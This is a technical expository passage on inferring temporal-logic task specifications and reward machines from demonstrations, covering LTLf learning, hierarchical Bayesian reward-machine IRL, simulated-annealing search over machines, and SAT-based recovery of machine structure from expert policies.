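Compositional ranking did much worse in a separate speed test with 20 traces and returned only three of the eight rules exactly. For example, it replaced "once $p$ happens, $q$ always holds" with the much looser "$p$ never happens, or $q$ eventually does".

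Afzal and colleagues also produced the traces in the main test by random walks, using an automaton for the correct rule to exclude incompatible moves, so the traces weren't demonstrations in the usual sense. The experiment shows that the method can recover a rule from many labelled examples, but not that it can infer one from an expert's purposeful choices.

### Why successful traces aren't enough

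A trace that satisfies a strict rule also satisfies every looser one, so successful demonstrations can't show that a rule is too loose. The loosest formula, "true", is also about as short as a formula can be, so preferring short formulas doesn't exclude it. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that automata have the same problem, since a DFA with one node can accept everything. They cite a 1967 result by Gold, which implies that no learner can be sure of eventually identifying the correct DFA or LTL$_f$ formula from positive examples alone. A learner therefore needs something beyond successful demonstrations to reject loose rules, whether it infers formulas or automata.

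Neider and Gavran's algorithm uses a logic solver to check whether any formula of size 1 separates the positive traces from the negative ones, then size 2, and so on. Keeping the formula small matters because a long enough formula can separate any two finite sets of traces by using "next" to list the places where they differ. Such a formula would be of little use on new traces.

The labels in a trace can also be wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) still requires positive and negative traces but allows for sensor errors. If a sensor misses the coffee, the good trace becomes –, –, o, which no longer satisfies the coffee formula. The method considers every trace within a fixed number of changes of the observed one and requires the formula to fit at least one of them. With two possible events, three steps and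 one allowed change, there are seven such traces, including c, –, o. Fahim and colleagues report that this recovers formulas closer to the correct ones than existing methods do.

Roy and colleagues manage without negative traces by preferring tight models. Among all models up to a given size that accept the demonstrations, they look for one for which no other accepts only some of the same traces. The size limit prevents the model from simply listing the demonstrations. However, a tight model again tends to include accidental details such as location D, as long as they fit within the size limit.

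A learner can also use what the expert could have done instead. The previous section's methods do this by comparing demonstrations with random behaviour. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) had already inferred LTL formulas from behaviour in an MDP by measuring how badly a trajectory violates a formula. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that the demonstrator's route is close to the most efficient one that completes the task, so a more efficient route that the demonstrator didn't take can serve as a negative example, as in DISS.

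### Templates and readability

Many learners need less data because they fix the form of the formula in advance. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) considers only combinations of three kinds of requirement: something holds throughout, certain subtasks eventually happen, and some subtasks come before others. It uses demonstrations labelled acceptable or unacceptable to calculate a probability for each formula. The coffee task fits this template.

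A template excludes most of the strange formulas that would otherwise fit a small sample, and the remaining formulas are easy to read. But it also excludes many ordinary tasks. This one cannot express "go to the mail room only if somebody has asked for the mail" or "if you spill the coffee, go back for more". If the expert follows such a rule, the learner can at best find the closest formula that the template allows.

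The choice of template can also determine what the learner finds. Afzal and colleagues ran their tool on 250 events from the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle in which five philosophers at a round table share five forks. With the template "always, $x$ implies something simple", the tool found that philosopher 3 doesn't eat while philosopher 4 is eating. With "always, $x$ implies eventually $y$ and eventually $z$", it found that philosopher 1, when hungry, eventually eats and goes back to thinking. Both rules describe the system correctly.

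Readability helps people catch the learner's mistakes. Somebody who reads "$p$ never happens, or $q$ eventually does" can see that this isn't the intended rule, but would find the same error hard to spot in a table of rewards. This advantage shrinks as formulas become more nested. In the speed test, compositional ranking also returned $\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{F}\,p \vee \mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,q)$, and few people could say at a glance which traces it accepts.

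Formulas also stay more compact than automata when a designer combines them. Joining two formulas with "and" only adds their lengths, while combining two automata can multiply their numbers of nodes.

### What a formula cannot express

Suppose a robot has to visit the office an even number of times. A DFA needs only two nodes, "even" and "odd", and switches between them whenever it reads o. No LTL$_f$ formula can express this rule.

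To see why, consider traces that contain only o. Every step looks the same, so a formula can distinguish traces of different lengths only by using "next" to look ahead to the end. A formula with "next" operators nested at most $k$ deep has the same truth value on all of these traces longer than $k$. But the correct answer keeps alternating between yes and no as the traces get longer, so every formula is wrong on some of them.

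LTL$_f$ can still count up to a fixed number. It can also express the rule "touch L and R alternately" from the three-cell task, because the last label shows which end comes next. The only thing it cannot express is repeated counting of identical events, and this limit is specific to LTL$_f$. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi) proposes a more expressive extension that requires essentially no extra computation. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) describes this extension as adding regular expressions, which is enough to express the even-visits rule.

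However, LTL can specify tasks that never end, such as requiring a robot to return to its charger infinitely often. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that reward machines can't express conditions on an infinite sequence. Afzal and colleagues therefore translate their formulas into Rabin automata, which can read infinite traces, and reward the agent each time it reaches one of the automaton's designated good nodes.

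A formula, like a DFA, doesn't record the size of the rewards. Camacho and colleagues let a designer attach a number to each formula, but those numbers can't be inferred from positive and negative labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest having a person specify the nodes and transitions of a reward machine and using IRL to learn the rewards. A formula could supply those nodes and transitions.

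## Bayesian inference of reward machines, with the structure given or unknown

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Zhou and Li (2022) have a person design a reward machine without specifying its rewards, then use Bayesian inference to estimate the rewards from demonstrations. Topper and colleagues also use Bayesian inference, but they infer the whole machine, including its transitions, which is a much larger problem. Zhou and Li's most complicated machine has 12 unknown numbers, while even the smallest of Topper and colleagues' problems has more than two billion candidate machines.

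### Drawing a machine with blanks

Zhou and Li use tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in one room, use it to unlock another room, drop the key and pick up a target object. The environment rewards only the final pickup, and the agent sees at most a seven-by-seven area of tiles in front of it.

The four nodes are easy to draw (before finding the key, before unlocking the door, after unlocking it, and finished), but the rewards are harder to choose. Agents that Zhou and Li trained on an ordinary reward machine with hand-picked rewards had learned nothing useful after five million steps.

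Part of the difficulty is how to reward the search for the key. If opening a door always earns a reward, the agent can collect it forever by opening and closing the same door, but if opening a door earns nothing, the agent gets no help with the search.

A symbolic reward machine can handle this because its transitions depend on predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the whole trajectory so far. A predicate can therefore involve counts as well as the current label. The reward on a transition can also be a formula. If no predicate is true, the machine stays at its current node and gives zero reward.

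For example, let $x_{\text{key}}$, $x_{\text{open}}$ and $x_{\text{close}}$ be the blanks for finding the key, opening a door and closing one. The machine pays for the $n$th door opening only if

$$n\,(x_{\text{open}} - x_{\text{close}}) < x_{\text{key}}.$$

With values of 0.5 for the key, 0.1 for opening and −0.1 for closing, the first two openings earn 0.1 each and later ones earn nothing. When the agent finds the key, it receives 0.5 minus the 0.2 already given, so opening doors gives it part of the key's reward early without increasing the total. With the same hand-picked numbers as before, agents trained on a machine with such predicates did better than those trained on the ordinary one.

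The counts are a second kind of memory alongside the nodes, so a product of environment states and nodes is no longer enough to make the reward Markovian. Zhou and Li therefore define the product on whole trajectories. The agent observes neither the node nor the counts. Instead, its policy network receives the last four frames or has a recurrent memory.

The designer can also constrain the values that fill the blanks. Some constraints restrict only a value's sign, such as requiring that closing a door never earns a positive reward. Others relate several values. In KeyCorridor, for example, the rewards for picking up the key and for dropping it unused must add up to zero or less, so the agent can't gain reward by repeatedly doing both.

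### Filling the blanks

Zhou and Li start from adversarial IRL, in which a policy learns to behave like the expert while a discriminator learns to tell their actions apart. The discriminator gives an action the probability

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

of coming from the expert, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $f$ is a learned reward. Putting the machine's reward directly in place of $f$ doesn't work well. A tiny change in a blank can switch a predicate from true to false, so there is no usable gradient. The machine's reward also depends on the whole trajectory, which makes it awkward to train on batches of separate steps.

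Their solution is to put another layer between the machine and the discriminator. In this model, the blanks determine the machine's rewards, and adding Gaussian noise to those rewards gives the rewards that the discriminator uses. This chain of unknowns is what makes the model hierarchical. A neural network $f$ approximates the noisy rewards, and a second network, the sampler, represents a Gaussian distribution over the blanks. Training repeats four steps:

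1. Fill the blanks with the sampler's mean and improve the policy using the machine's rewards.
2. Draw 16 sets of values for the blanks from the sampler.
3. Adjust $f$ so that the discriminator works better, while keeping $f$ close to the machine's rewards under those 16 sets.
4. Adjust the sampler towards values that bring the machine's rewards closer to $f$, with a heavy penalty if its mean violates the constraints.

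"Close" means a small squared difference because the noise is Gaussian. The prior is uniform over values that satisfy the constraints and zero elsewhere, and the penalty in the last step approximates this prior.

The filled-in numbers don't necessarily measure what the expert values, because at the ideal solution $f(s,a)$ equals the log-probability of the expert's action. The same kind of reward made coin-tossing optimal in the three-cell task, although it contained no information about the task. Here the machine's nodes, predicates and constraints provide that information, and the demonstrations are used to tune the numbers.

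### Results in three tasks

The experiments cover three tasks of increasing difficulty. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a target. KeyCorridor is the task described above. In ObstructedMaze, the agent must fetch a ball from a locked room, but the keys are inside boxes and another ball blocks each locked door. The positions of doors and objects change at random between episodes.

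With ten demonstrations, the method trained successful policies on all three. GAIL and GAN-GCL, two adversarial IRL methods without a machine, earned almost no reward. Zhou and Li gave them the same recurrent reward network, so a lack of memory doesn't fully explain their failure. Agents trained on the environment's own reward needed more training and performed worse than agents trained on the learned machine.

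Zhou and Li then varied the demonstrations and constraints. Returns here are average rewards from the environment for finishing the task:

| Test | DoorKey | KeyCorridor | ObstructedMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | return of at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 | at least 0.7 |
| No constraints | works, but more slowly | fails | fails |
| Sign constraints only | not reported | works, with less practice | works |
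| Random values that satisfy the constraints | some success | no success | not reported |

One demonstration is enough because the designer has already supplied most of the solution. The demonstrations still matter, because in KeyCorridor random values failed even when they satisfied every constraint, and the learned values did better than two sets that Zhou and Li chose by hand. The comparisons between blanks weren't needed, and in KeyCorridor they seem to have excluded some good values.

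The learned machines also transferred to larger grids. Zhou and Li filled in the DoorKey machine on an 8-by-8 grid and used it on a 16-by-16 one. They moved the KeyCorridor machine from a 7-by-7 grid to 10-by-10 and 16-by-16 grids, and an ObstructedMaze machine from two rooms to nine. In each case, agents learned faster with the machine than with the environment's reward.

The ObstructedMaze experiments also show how much the results depend on the machine's design. Zhou and Li designed three machines for this task. After the agent unlocks a door, the most elaborate one goes back through the stored experience, cancels the rewards for minor actions and rewards only those that led to the unlocking, such as opening the box that held the right key. This machine did best in the two-room maze but worst in the nine-room maze, possibly because its rewards became too sparse in the larger maze.

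### Inferring the whole machine

Topper and colleagues assume that the reward machine's structure is unknown. They have the environment's transition probabilities and a labelling function, but the demonstrations don't include rewards or the machine's nodes.

Ordinary Bayesian IRL treats a demonstration as a list of state–action pairs. Topper and colleagues use triples $(s_i, \lambda_i, a_i)$ instead, where $\lambda_i$ is the trace up to the moment when the expert chose action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Running $\lambda_i$ through a candidate machine gives a node, so each triple becomes a state–action pair on that candidate's product. In the coffee corridor, the demonstration left, right, right becomes:

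| Triple | On the three-node coffee machine | On a one-node machine |
|---|---|---|
| (H, empty trace, left) | left in (H, $u_0$) | left in H |
| (C, "c", right) | right in (C, $u_1$) | right in C |
| (H, "c, –", right) | right in (H, $u_1$) | right in H |

Every candidate therefore gives its own account of where the robot is on the product, and the likelihood measures how sensible the expert's choices look under that account. It uses the Boltzmann model on the candidate's product:

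$$P(\mathcal{D}|R) \propto \prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a_i,R)}}{\sum_a e^{\alpha Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a,R)}}.$$

$Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a,R)$ is the optimal value of action $a$ in state $s_i$ at the node that $\lambda_i$ reaches in machine $R$. The algorithm has to solve the product by policy iteration for every candidate it evaluates.

With $\alpha = 50$, the value Topper and colleagues use, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the coffee machine gives the three choices in the corridor a probability of 0.99. A one-node machine can't give them more than 0.25, whatever its rewards, because the demonstration goes both left and right from the same hallway state, and the machine's action probabilities there are the same on both visits. After ten such demonstrations, the coffee machine is over 900,000 times as likely as the best possible one-node machine.

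### Counting the candidates

A machine with $n$ nodes and $m$ labels has $nm$ table entries, each with a target node and a reward. One of the test problems is a coffee delivery task with three nodes and two possible rewards, 0 and 1. Its labels are coffee, office, decoration and the empty label. Each of the 12 entries has three possible targets and two possible rewards, so the number of machines is

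$$3^{12} \times 2^{12} = 531{,}441 \times 4{,}096 \approx 2.2 \text{ billion}.$$

Some of these machines are redundant. Topper and colleagues exclude machines with unreachable nodes and machines whose rewards are all zero. If machines that differ only in how their nodes are numbered count as one, just under a billion remain. Another test problem has four nodes, five labels and three rewards, which gives $12^{20}$ machines, or about $4 \times 10^{21}$.

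Checking every candidate is therefore impractical, and the candidates can't be averaged the way Bayesian IRL often averages ordinary rewards. The average of two reward tables is another reward table, but if one machine moves to $u_1$ on reading "coffee" and another moves to $u_2$, there is no obvious machine in between. Topper and colleagues instead look for a single machine with high posterior probability.

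### A prior for simple machines

Early experiments used a uniform prior, but Topper and colleagues found it useful to favour machines that mostly do nothing. For each table entry, the prior gives a probability $p_r = 3/4$ to a reward of zero and $p_t = 3/5$ to staying at the same node. It divides the remaining probability equally among the alternatives. If $i$ entries have zero reward, $j$ are self-loops and there are $G$ possible rewards, then

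$$P(R) \propto p_r^{\,i}\left(\frac{1-p_r}{G-1}\right)^{nm-i} p_t^{\,j}\left(\frac{1-p_t}{n-1}\right)^{nm-j}.$$

With three nodes and two possible rewards, a reward of 0 is three times as probable as a reward of 1, and a self-loop is three times as probable as a move to a particular other node. The coffee machine for the corridor fits this prior well, since eight of its nine rewards are zero and seven of its nine transitions are self-loops. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) cites priors over automata going back to 2010, but those are for models of sequences without actions.

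The prior is useful only if $\alpha$ is high enough. Suppose a wrong machine gives a reward of 1 for picking up the coffee as well as 1 for delivering it. The extra reward makes the first move to the left look more valuable. At $\alpha = 5$, this machine gives the corridor demonstration a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the correct machine. Ten demonstrations are nearly nine times as probable under the wrong machine, which outweighs the prior's factor of three against the extra reward. At $\alpha = 50$, both machines give the demonstrations almost the same probability, so the prior makes the correct one more probable overall.

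However, a high $\alpha$ makes searching difficult. Similar machines can have likelihoods that differ by many orders of magnitude, so a search that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck.

### Annealing with a modified rule

Topper and colleagues search by simulated annealing, which DISS also used. The search starts from a random machine $R_1$, proposes a changed version $R_2$ and decides whether to move to it. Let $\ell$ be the likelihood of $R_2$ divided by that of $R_1$, and let $\rho$ be the same ratio for their prior probabilities. In the usual rule, the probability of moving is

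$$\min\big(1,\ (\ell\rho)^{1/T}\big).$$

The temperature $T$ starts high, so that the search accepts many worse machines, and then falls, from 100,000 to 300 in the coffee task. High temperatures are necessary because the likelihood ratios are extreme, but they also almost eliminate the prior's influence. Even at $T = 300$, a threefold advantage in the prior shrinks to a factor of $3^{1/300} \approx 1.004$.

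The modified rule applies the temperature to the likelihood only:

$$\min\big(1,\ \ell^{1/T}\rho\big).$$

The advantage is now threefold at every temperature. At the end, the algorithm returns the machine with the highest $P(\mathcal{D}|R)^{1/T}P(R)$ among all those it has evaluated, with $T$ set to the lowest temperature.

The highest-scoring machine is not necessarily the most probable one under the original model, because the score counts every 300 of the expert's decisions as one. The coffee demonstrations contain at most 10,000 decisions, so they count as at most about 33. Topper and colleagues set the lowest temperature so that the prior can still decide between machines that fit the demonstrations about equally well.

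The size of the proposed changes also matters. In early trials, changing one entry at a time was not enough to escape a poor machine, because several entries often have to change together. The final version changes each target and each reward independently with a probability that starts at one half. In the coffee task, the probability falls to 1/12, which gives about two changes per proposal.

### Three gridworlds

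The first test is the recharging grid from the work on task specifications, with its lava and drying rules. In the second, a robot brings coffee to an office without stepping on decorations, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The third is the same as the second but without slipping, and one coffee machine makes strong coffee while the other makes weak coffee. Delivering strong coffee earns a reward of 2, and weak coffee earns 1.

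Topper and colleagues ran the search three times for each task and kept the machine with the best score. They then computed an optimal policy for that machine and measured its average reward over 100 episodes:

| | Recharging | Coffee | Two coffees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1,000 of 25 steps | 100 of 100 steps | 300 of 100 steps |
| Machines sampled per run | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
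| Expert's average reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average reward | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| Learned machine | misses the drying rule | correct | one wrong transition |

In the coffee task, the search found exactly the right machine after sampling at most 3,000 of the 2.2 billion possible machines, so the likelihood must guide the search well, at least on small problems.

The learner can collect more reward than the expert because the expert makes random mistakes. The learner's noise model treats these as mistakes, so the learner doesn't need a reward machine that makes every demonstrated action optimal. Once it has a machine, it always takes the best action under that machine. Even a small error rate can greatly reduce the expert's reward. If one move in a hundred were a fatal mistake, the expert would complete a 50-move route only about 60 per cent of the time, yet 99 per cent of the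 recorded moves would still point to the right goal.

The improvement is clearest with two coffees, where the learner always delivers the strong one. In the single-coffee task, the difference of 0.13 is only about two standard errors, assuming every episode earns either 0 or 1. The learner's 0.68 is probably close to the best possible result, since the learner had the correct machine and its remaining failures could come from slipping.

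In the two-coffee task, the learner found separate nodes for the two coffees and gave them the correct rewards. Memarian and colleagues' yes-or-no automaton couldn't represent a preference between two drinks. This result is the strongest evidence that graded rewards can be learned from behaviour alone.

Inference was easier because every reward was known to be 0, 1 or 2, which left only where each value belonged to be worked out. The fixed $\alpha$ also helps to set the scale of the rewards. Behaviour can't determine both the scale and $\alpha$, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing $\alpha$ by ten leaves all the expert's action probabilities unchanged.

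### Errors that the scores hide

The learner earned a perfect score in the recharging grid even though its machine wrongly allows recharging while wet. The best route there doesn't cross water, so the mistake didn't lower its score. Topper and colleagues explain that the expert rarely got wet, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about the rule. DISS had learned the rule from two demonstrations, helped by a slip into the water and the detour that followed. Topper and colleagues' version of the grid has no slipping, so even a thousand demonstrations could contain few such detours.

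More data from the same policy may not help to distinguish between two models. Murjani and Patel prove that if two candidate models give the same probability to everything a fixed policy can produce, the odds between them stay at the prior odds however much data that policy generates. Their proof concerns memory in the environment's dynamics, but the same calculation applies to rewards. They give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. The planner can never learn from past records whether the delays would have continued, but could find out by sending a single shipment on the route during that period.

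The error in the two-coffee machine is also harmless only in the training grid. Stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee should end the task without a reward, but in the learned machine it turns the strong coffee into weak coffee, which still earns 1 on delivery. The robot would therefore step on a decoration in a building where the detour was long enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, seven extra steps are enough, because they discount the reward of 2 to 0.96, compared with 1 for the direct route.

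A test in a second grid could have exposed both mistakes. Zhou and Li tested their machines in larger grids, but they measured task success and had no true values to compare with those inferred for the blanks.

The reliability of the search is also hard to judge. Topper and colleagues keep the best of three runs, which is reasonable, but they don't report how often a single run succeeds. They had to tune $\alpha$ and the temperatures, and they fixed the number of nodes at its true value. They also didn't run a competing method. They ruled out the lattice search because it takes too much computation, and they relied on Memarian and colleagues' results to show that memoryless IRL fails. The experiments therefore show that annealing can find good machines in small grids, but not that it does so better than another search.

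### Removing the assumptions

Topper and colleagues suggest treating the number of nodes as another unknown and sampling with reversible-jump Markov chain Monte Carlo, which can move between machines of different sizes. A 2025 algorithm by Shehab and colleagues instead starts with one node and adds more until a logic solver finds a machine consistent with the expert's choices. The user needs only an upper bound on the number of nodes. Ordinary IRL on the product then finds the rewards, so the user doesn't have to list the possible reward values either.

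In exchange, their method needs more information about the expert. It uses the expert's action probabilities after every possible trace up to a certain length, whereas Topper and colleagues use recorded actions. The first version of their paper left learning from a finite set of demonstrations to future work.

Topper and colleagues also proposed letting the learner ask what the expert would do in the states where it is most uncertain. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, similarly request extensions of particular trajectories to reduce the data needed. They also don't assume that the labels are supplied.

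## What an expert's policy reveals about its reward machine

Topper and colleagues' learner missed the drying rule because the expert rarely got wet, so the recordings contained little evidence of what it would do afterwards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) works out how much of the reward machine a learner could recover if it had the expert's action probabilities after every possible sequence of events. The paper then replaces these probabilities with recorded demonstrations. Its algorithm is the one mentioned above that adds nodes until a machine fits.

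Their running example is a robot that patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D, over and over. The rooms are the quadrants of a four-by-four grid, so each has four cells and borders two others. The robot moves in four directions and occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, write the patrol machine as a short program. Each of its four nodes waits for one room and ignores the others:

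| Node | Waits for | Then moves to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | A | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | B | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ | C | $u_3$ | 0 |
| $u_3$ | D | $u_0$ | 1 |

### A policy indexed by state and trace

The expert knows which room comes next, so it follows a policy on the product, $\pi_{\text{prod}}(a|s,u)$. An observer sees the state $s$ but not the node $u$. However, the observer also sees the trace $\sigma$, and the trace determines the node. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe the expert's behaviour with a policy indexed by state and trace, which they call a prefix tree policy:

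$$\pi(a|s,\sigma) = \pi_{\text{prod}}\big(a\,|\,s,\ \delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)\big).$$

Here $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ is the node the machine reaches from $u_0$ after reading all of $\sigma$, including the label of the starting cell. The policy covers every trace the environment can produce and every state in which that trace can end. After the trace AAABC, for example, the robot can be in only one cell of room C, and the machine is at $u_3$. The depth-$l$ policy is the part that covers traces of up to $l$ labels.

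The expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum entropy IRL. The experiments with exact policies use $\gamma = 0.9$ and a weight of $\sigma = 1$ on the bonus (this $\sigma$ is not the trace).

### A test for hidden memory

The method relies on a short lemma. If two traces can end in the same state, and the expert's action probabilities in that state depend on which trace led there, then the traces lead to different nodes of the reward machine. This follows because the expert's choice depends only on the state and the node, so if the node were the same, the probabilities would be too.

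With an entropy weight of 0.2, the soft expert in the coffee corridor walks left from the hallway, away from the office, 64 per cent of the time when it has coffee. Solving the same equations for the start of the episode shows that it goes left, towards the coffee, only 43 per cent of the time. The two probabilities differ in the same cell, so the expert must be keeping track of something besides its position, and the machine needs at least two nodes. The lemma doesn't require either choice to be sensible, so this holds even though the behaviour looks like poor evidence of a plan to fetch coffee and deliver it.

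The converse of the lemma doesn't hold. An expert may behave identically at two different nodes, so equal probabilities don't prove that two traces end at the same node.

The lemma also applies to a suboptimal expert, as long as their choices depend only on the state and the node. But the memory it detects may not be part of the task. In Krishnan and colleagues' parking experiment, a driver would steer differently at different speeds. If the recorded state left out the speed, the driver's actions in the same recorded state could vary with the trace, because the trace carries information about the speed. The test would then find "memory" even if the reward depended only on the car's position. An expert who gets tired would cause the same problem.

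If the lemma separates two traces, Shehab and colleagues call the pair a negative example. In the patrol, the traces A, ABA and ABCBA all end in room A, but the robot should head next for B, C and D respectively. All three traces can end in the room's cell nearest the centre of the grid, and the robot behaves differently there after each one, so the machine needs at least three nodes.

No trace that ends in room A can reveal the fourth node, because reading A always moves the machine out of $u_0$. The evidence for it comes from comparing the ways into the room:

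| Robot enters A from | Next room due before entering | Next room due after entering |
|---|---|---|
| B | A, C or D | B, C or D |
| D | A, B or C | B, B or C |

In each row, the robot behaves differently in the three cases before it enters, so they require three different nodes. If the machine had only three nodes, both rows would use all of them. Reading A would then have to lead to three different nodes in the top row but only two in the bottom row, which is impossible. So the machine needs at least four nodes, and traces of five labels are enough to show this.

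### From pairs of traces to a machine

For larger problems, Shehab and colleagues do this reasoning with a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical constraints. Each variable $b_{ikj}$ is true when reading label $k$ at node $i$ leads to node $j$. A machine with four nodes and four labels has 64 such variables and $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible transition tables.

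One set of constraints ensures that each label leads from each node to exactly one node. The others come from the pairs. For each label $k$, let $B_k$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $b_{ikj}$. Let $e_1$ be a column with a 1 for the starting node and 0 for the others. Following the trace ABA then gives the column

$$B_A^\top B_B^\top B_A^\top e_1,$$

which has a single 1, at the node where the trace ends. For the pair A and ABA, the constraint is that this column and $B_A^\top e_1$ don't have their 1 in the same place.

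The algorithm first tries a machine with one node. A single negative example rules this out, because every trace would end at the same node. The algorithm then tries two nodes, three, and so on until the solver finds a machine that satisfies every constraint. It therefore returns a one-node machine only if the behaviour shows no sign of memory.

The learner can optionally require the machine to be non-stuttering, which greatly reduces the work. In a non-stuttering machine, a label that has just moved the machine into a node keeps it there when the label repeats. The patrol machine has this property, since spending three steps in room A has the same effect as spending one. The learner can therefore ignore consecutive repeats and treat AAAB as AB.

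| Patrol with traces of up to 6 labels | Pairs | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the non-stuttering assumption | 168,341 | 6.97 s |
| With it | 7,264 | 0.81 s |

These solver times exclude the time needed to encode the pairs as constraints, where Shehab and colleagues report the largest saving. The assumption made the whole procedure orders of magnitude faster, and the solver recovered the correct machine with or without it.

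The non-stuttering assumption excludes machines that count consecutive steps, such as one that rewards waiting in a room for exactly three steps. It can also increase the number of nodes. The rule "visit the office an even number of times" needs two nodes if every reading of the office label counts as a visit. A non-stuttering machine can count only separate visits, and it needs four nodes to record both whether the count is odd and whether the robot is still in the office. The DISS experiments similarly collapsed repeated colours in their traces.

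Shehab and colleagues checked whether the answer is unique by adding a constraint that forbids each solution the solver finds and running the solver again. For the patrol with traces of up to six labels, they found six solutions, all of which are the correct machine with its nodes numbered differently. The starting node always comes first, and the other three can be numbered in $3! = 6$ ways.

### Filling in the rewards

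The solver finds only the reward machine's transitions. The algorithm then forms the product of this machine and the environment and copies the expert's action probabilities onto its nodes. If several traces lead to the same node, the algorithm can use the probabilities from any of them, because the constraints guarantee that these agree wherever they can be compared.

What remains is ordinary IRL with a known policy. The soft Bellman equations make it a linear problem. With an entropy weight of 1, the log-probability of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so

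$$\log \pi(a|s,u) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[\delta_r(u,L(s')) + \gamma V(s',u')\big] - V(s,u),$$

where $u'$ is the node after reading the label of $s'$. The left side is known, and the unknowns are the machine's rewards $\delta_r$ and the values $V$. In the patrol, there are 16 rewards and 48 values, because each of the 16 cells is compatible with three nodes. Four actions in each of the 48 product states give 192 equations.

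Shehab and colleagues require the reward to depend only on the node and the next label. Without this restriction, the learner could again use the log-probability of each action as the reward, which was uninformative in the three-cell example.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even then, potential-based shaping keeps the rewards from being unique, so Shehab and colleagues aim for a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. They call two machines policy-equivalent in a labelled environment if the machines' soft-optimal policies give the same action probabilities for every state and trace.

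Two machines that give the same rewards on every trace are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can give different rewards, as with the shaped coffee machine. The known entropy weight still fixes the scale of the rewards, much as the fixed $\alpha$ did for Topper and colleagues.

The definition also depends on the environment. In the coffee corridor, the episode ends on delivery, so the last row of the machine's table never affects what the robot does. Any entries in that row would give a policy-equivalent machine. In a building where the robot carries on after delivery, those entries could affect its behavior.

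### How long the traces must be

A machine that fits all traces of up to six labels could still be wrong about longer ones. Shehab and colleagues prove that there is a length beyond which this can't happen. If the true machine has at most $u_{\max}$ nodes and the environment has $|S|$ states, it is enough to know the expert's policy for traces of up to

$$l = |S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

labels. The algorithm then returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

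The proof supposes that this is false and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the learned machine satisfies every pair up to length $l$ but violates a pair that includes a longer trace. It puts two traces, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, at the same node, although the expert acts differently after them in some state $s^*$.
2. Take a trajectory that produces $\sigma$ and ends in $s^*$. Run the true machine and the learned machine along it side by side, and write down the environment state and both nodes at each step. There are at most $|S| \times u_{\max} \times u_{\max} = l$ different combinations.
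3. If the trajectory has more than $l$ steps, some combination must occur twice. Cutting out the part between the two occurrences leaves a possible trajectory that still ends in $s^*$ and at the same two nodes. Repeating this gives a trace of at most $l$ labels. The same can be done for $\sigma'$.
4. The two shortened traces still end at the same node of the learned machine. They also end at the same nodes of the true machine as the originals, so the expert still acts differently after them in $s^*$. They are therefore a pair of length at most $l$ that the learned machine violates, which contradicts the first step.

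The square appears because the shortened trace must end at the same node as the original in both the true and the learned machine. Cutting a segment that loops only in the true machine might change where the learned machine ends up.

For the patrol, the formula gives $16 \times 4^2 = 256$ labels. The grid can produce more than $10^{77}$ traces of that length, even leaving out those that repeat a label, so nobody could list the whole policy. The theorem is useful because it shows that a finite amount of information is enough, but it isn't a practical recipe. In the experiments, much shorter traces were enough to recover the patrol and stacking machines:

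| Example | States | Nodes allowed | Length from the theorem | Length used | Pairs | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |
| Stacking blocks | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s |
| Stacking with a bad block | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 s |

The hallway version has fewer states but needs longer traces. The robot has to pass through the hallway, labelled H, between rooms, so the shortest trace that reaches $u_3$ is AHBHC instead of ABC.

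In the stacking task, a robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles, one block at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for building three particular stacks, a, b and c, in that order. The other 57 of the 60 possible arrangements all have the label I, for intermediate. The solver found two machines, both correct, that differ only in the order of their two later nodes.

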